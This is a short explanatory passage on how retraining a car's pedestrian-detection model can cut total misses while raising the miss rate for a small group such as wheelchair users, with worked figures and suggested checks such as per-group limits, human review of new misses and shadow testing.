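The total number of misses falls from 400 to 300, but the new version misses 80 people whom the old one found. Suppose the set includes 200 wheelchair users, of whom the old version missed 10. If the new version finds 5 of those 10, but 30 of the 80 new misses are wheelchair users, it misses 35 wheelchair users in total. Their miss rate rises from 5% to 17.5%.

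This can happen even when training works as intended, because training reduces the average loss. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the examples and all groups start with the same loss, the loss for wheelchair users can double and the average will still fall, as long as the loss for everyone else falls by slightly more than 0.5%.

Before retraining, developers can set a limit for each important group on how many people the new version may miss that the old one found, and have people examine every such miss at a distance where the car could still have stopped. This is more practical than allowing no new misses, which would block many good updates because some results near the detection threshold change by chance. Developers should keep the old failures as a permanent check, alongside the fresh test encounters that each new version needs.

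The maker can also run the new version silently in customers' cars while only the old one controls the brakes. Comparing their outputs shows where the two disagree on real streets, but it cannot reveal pedestrians whom both versions miss.
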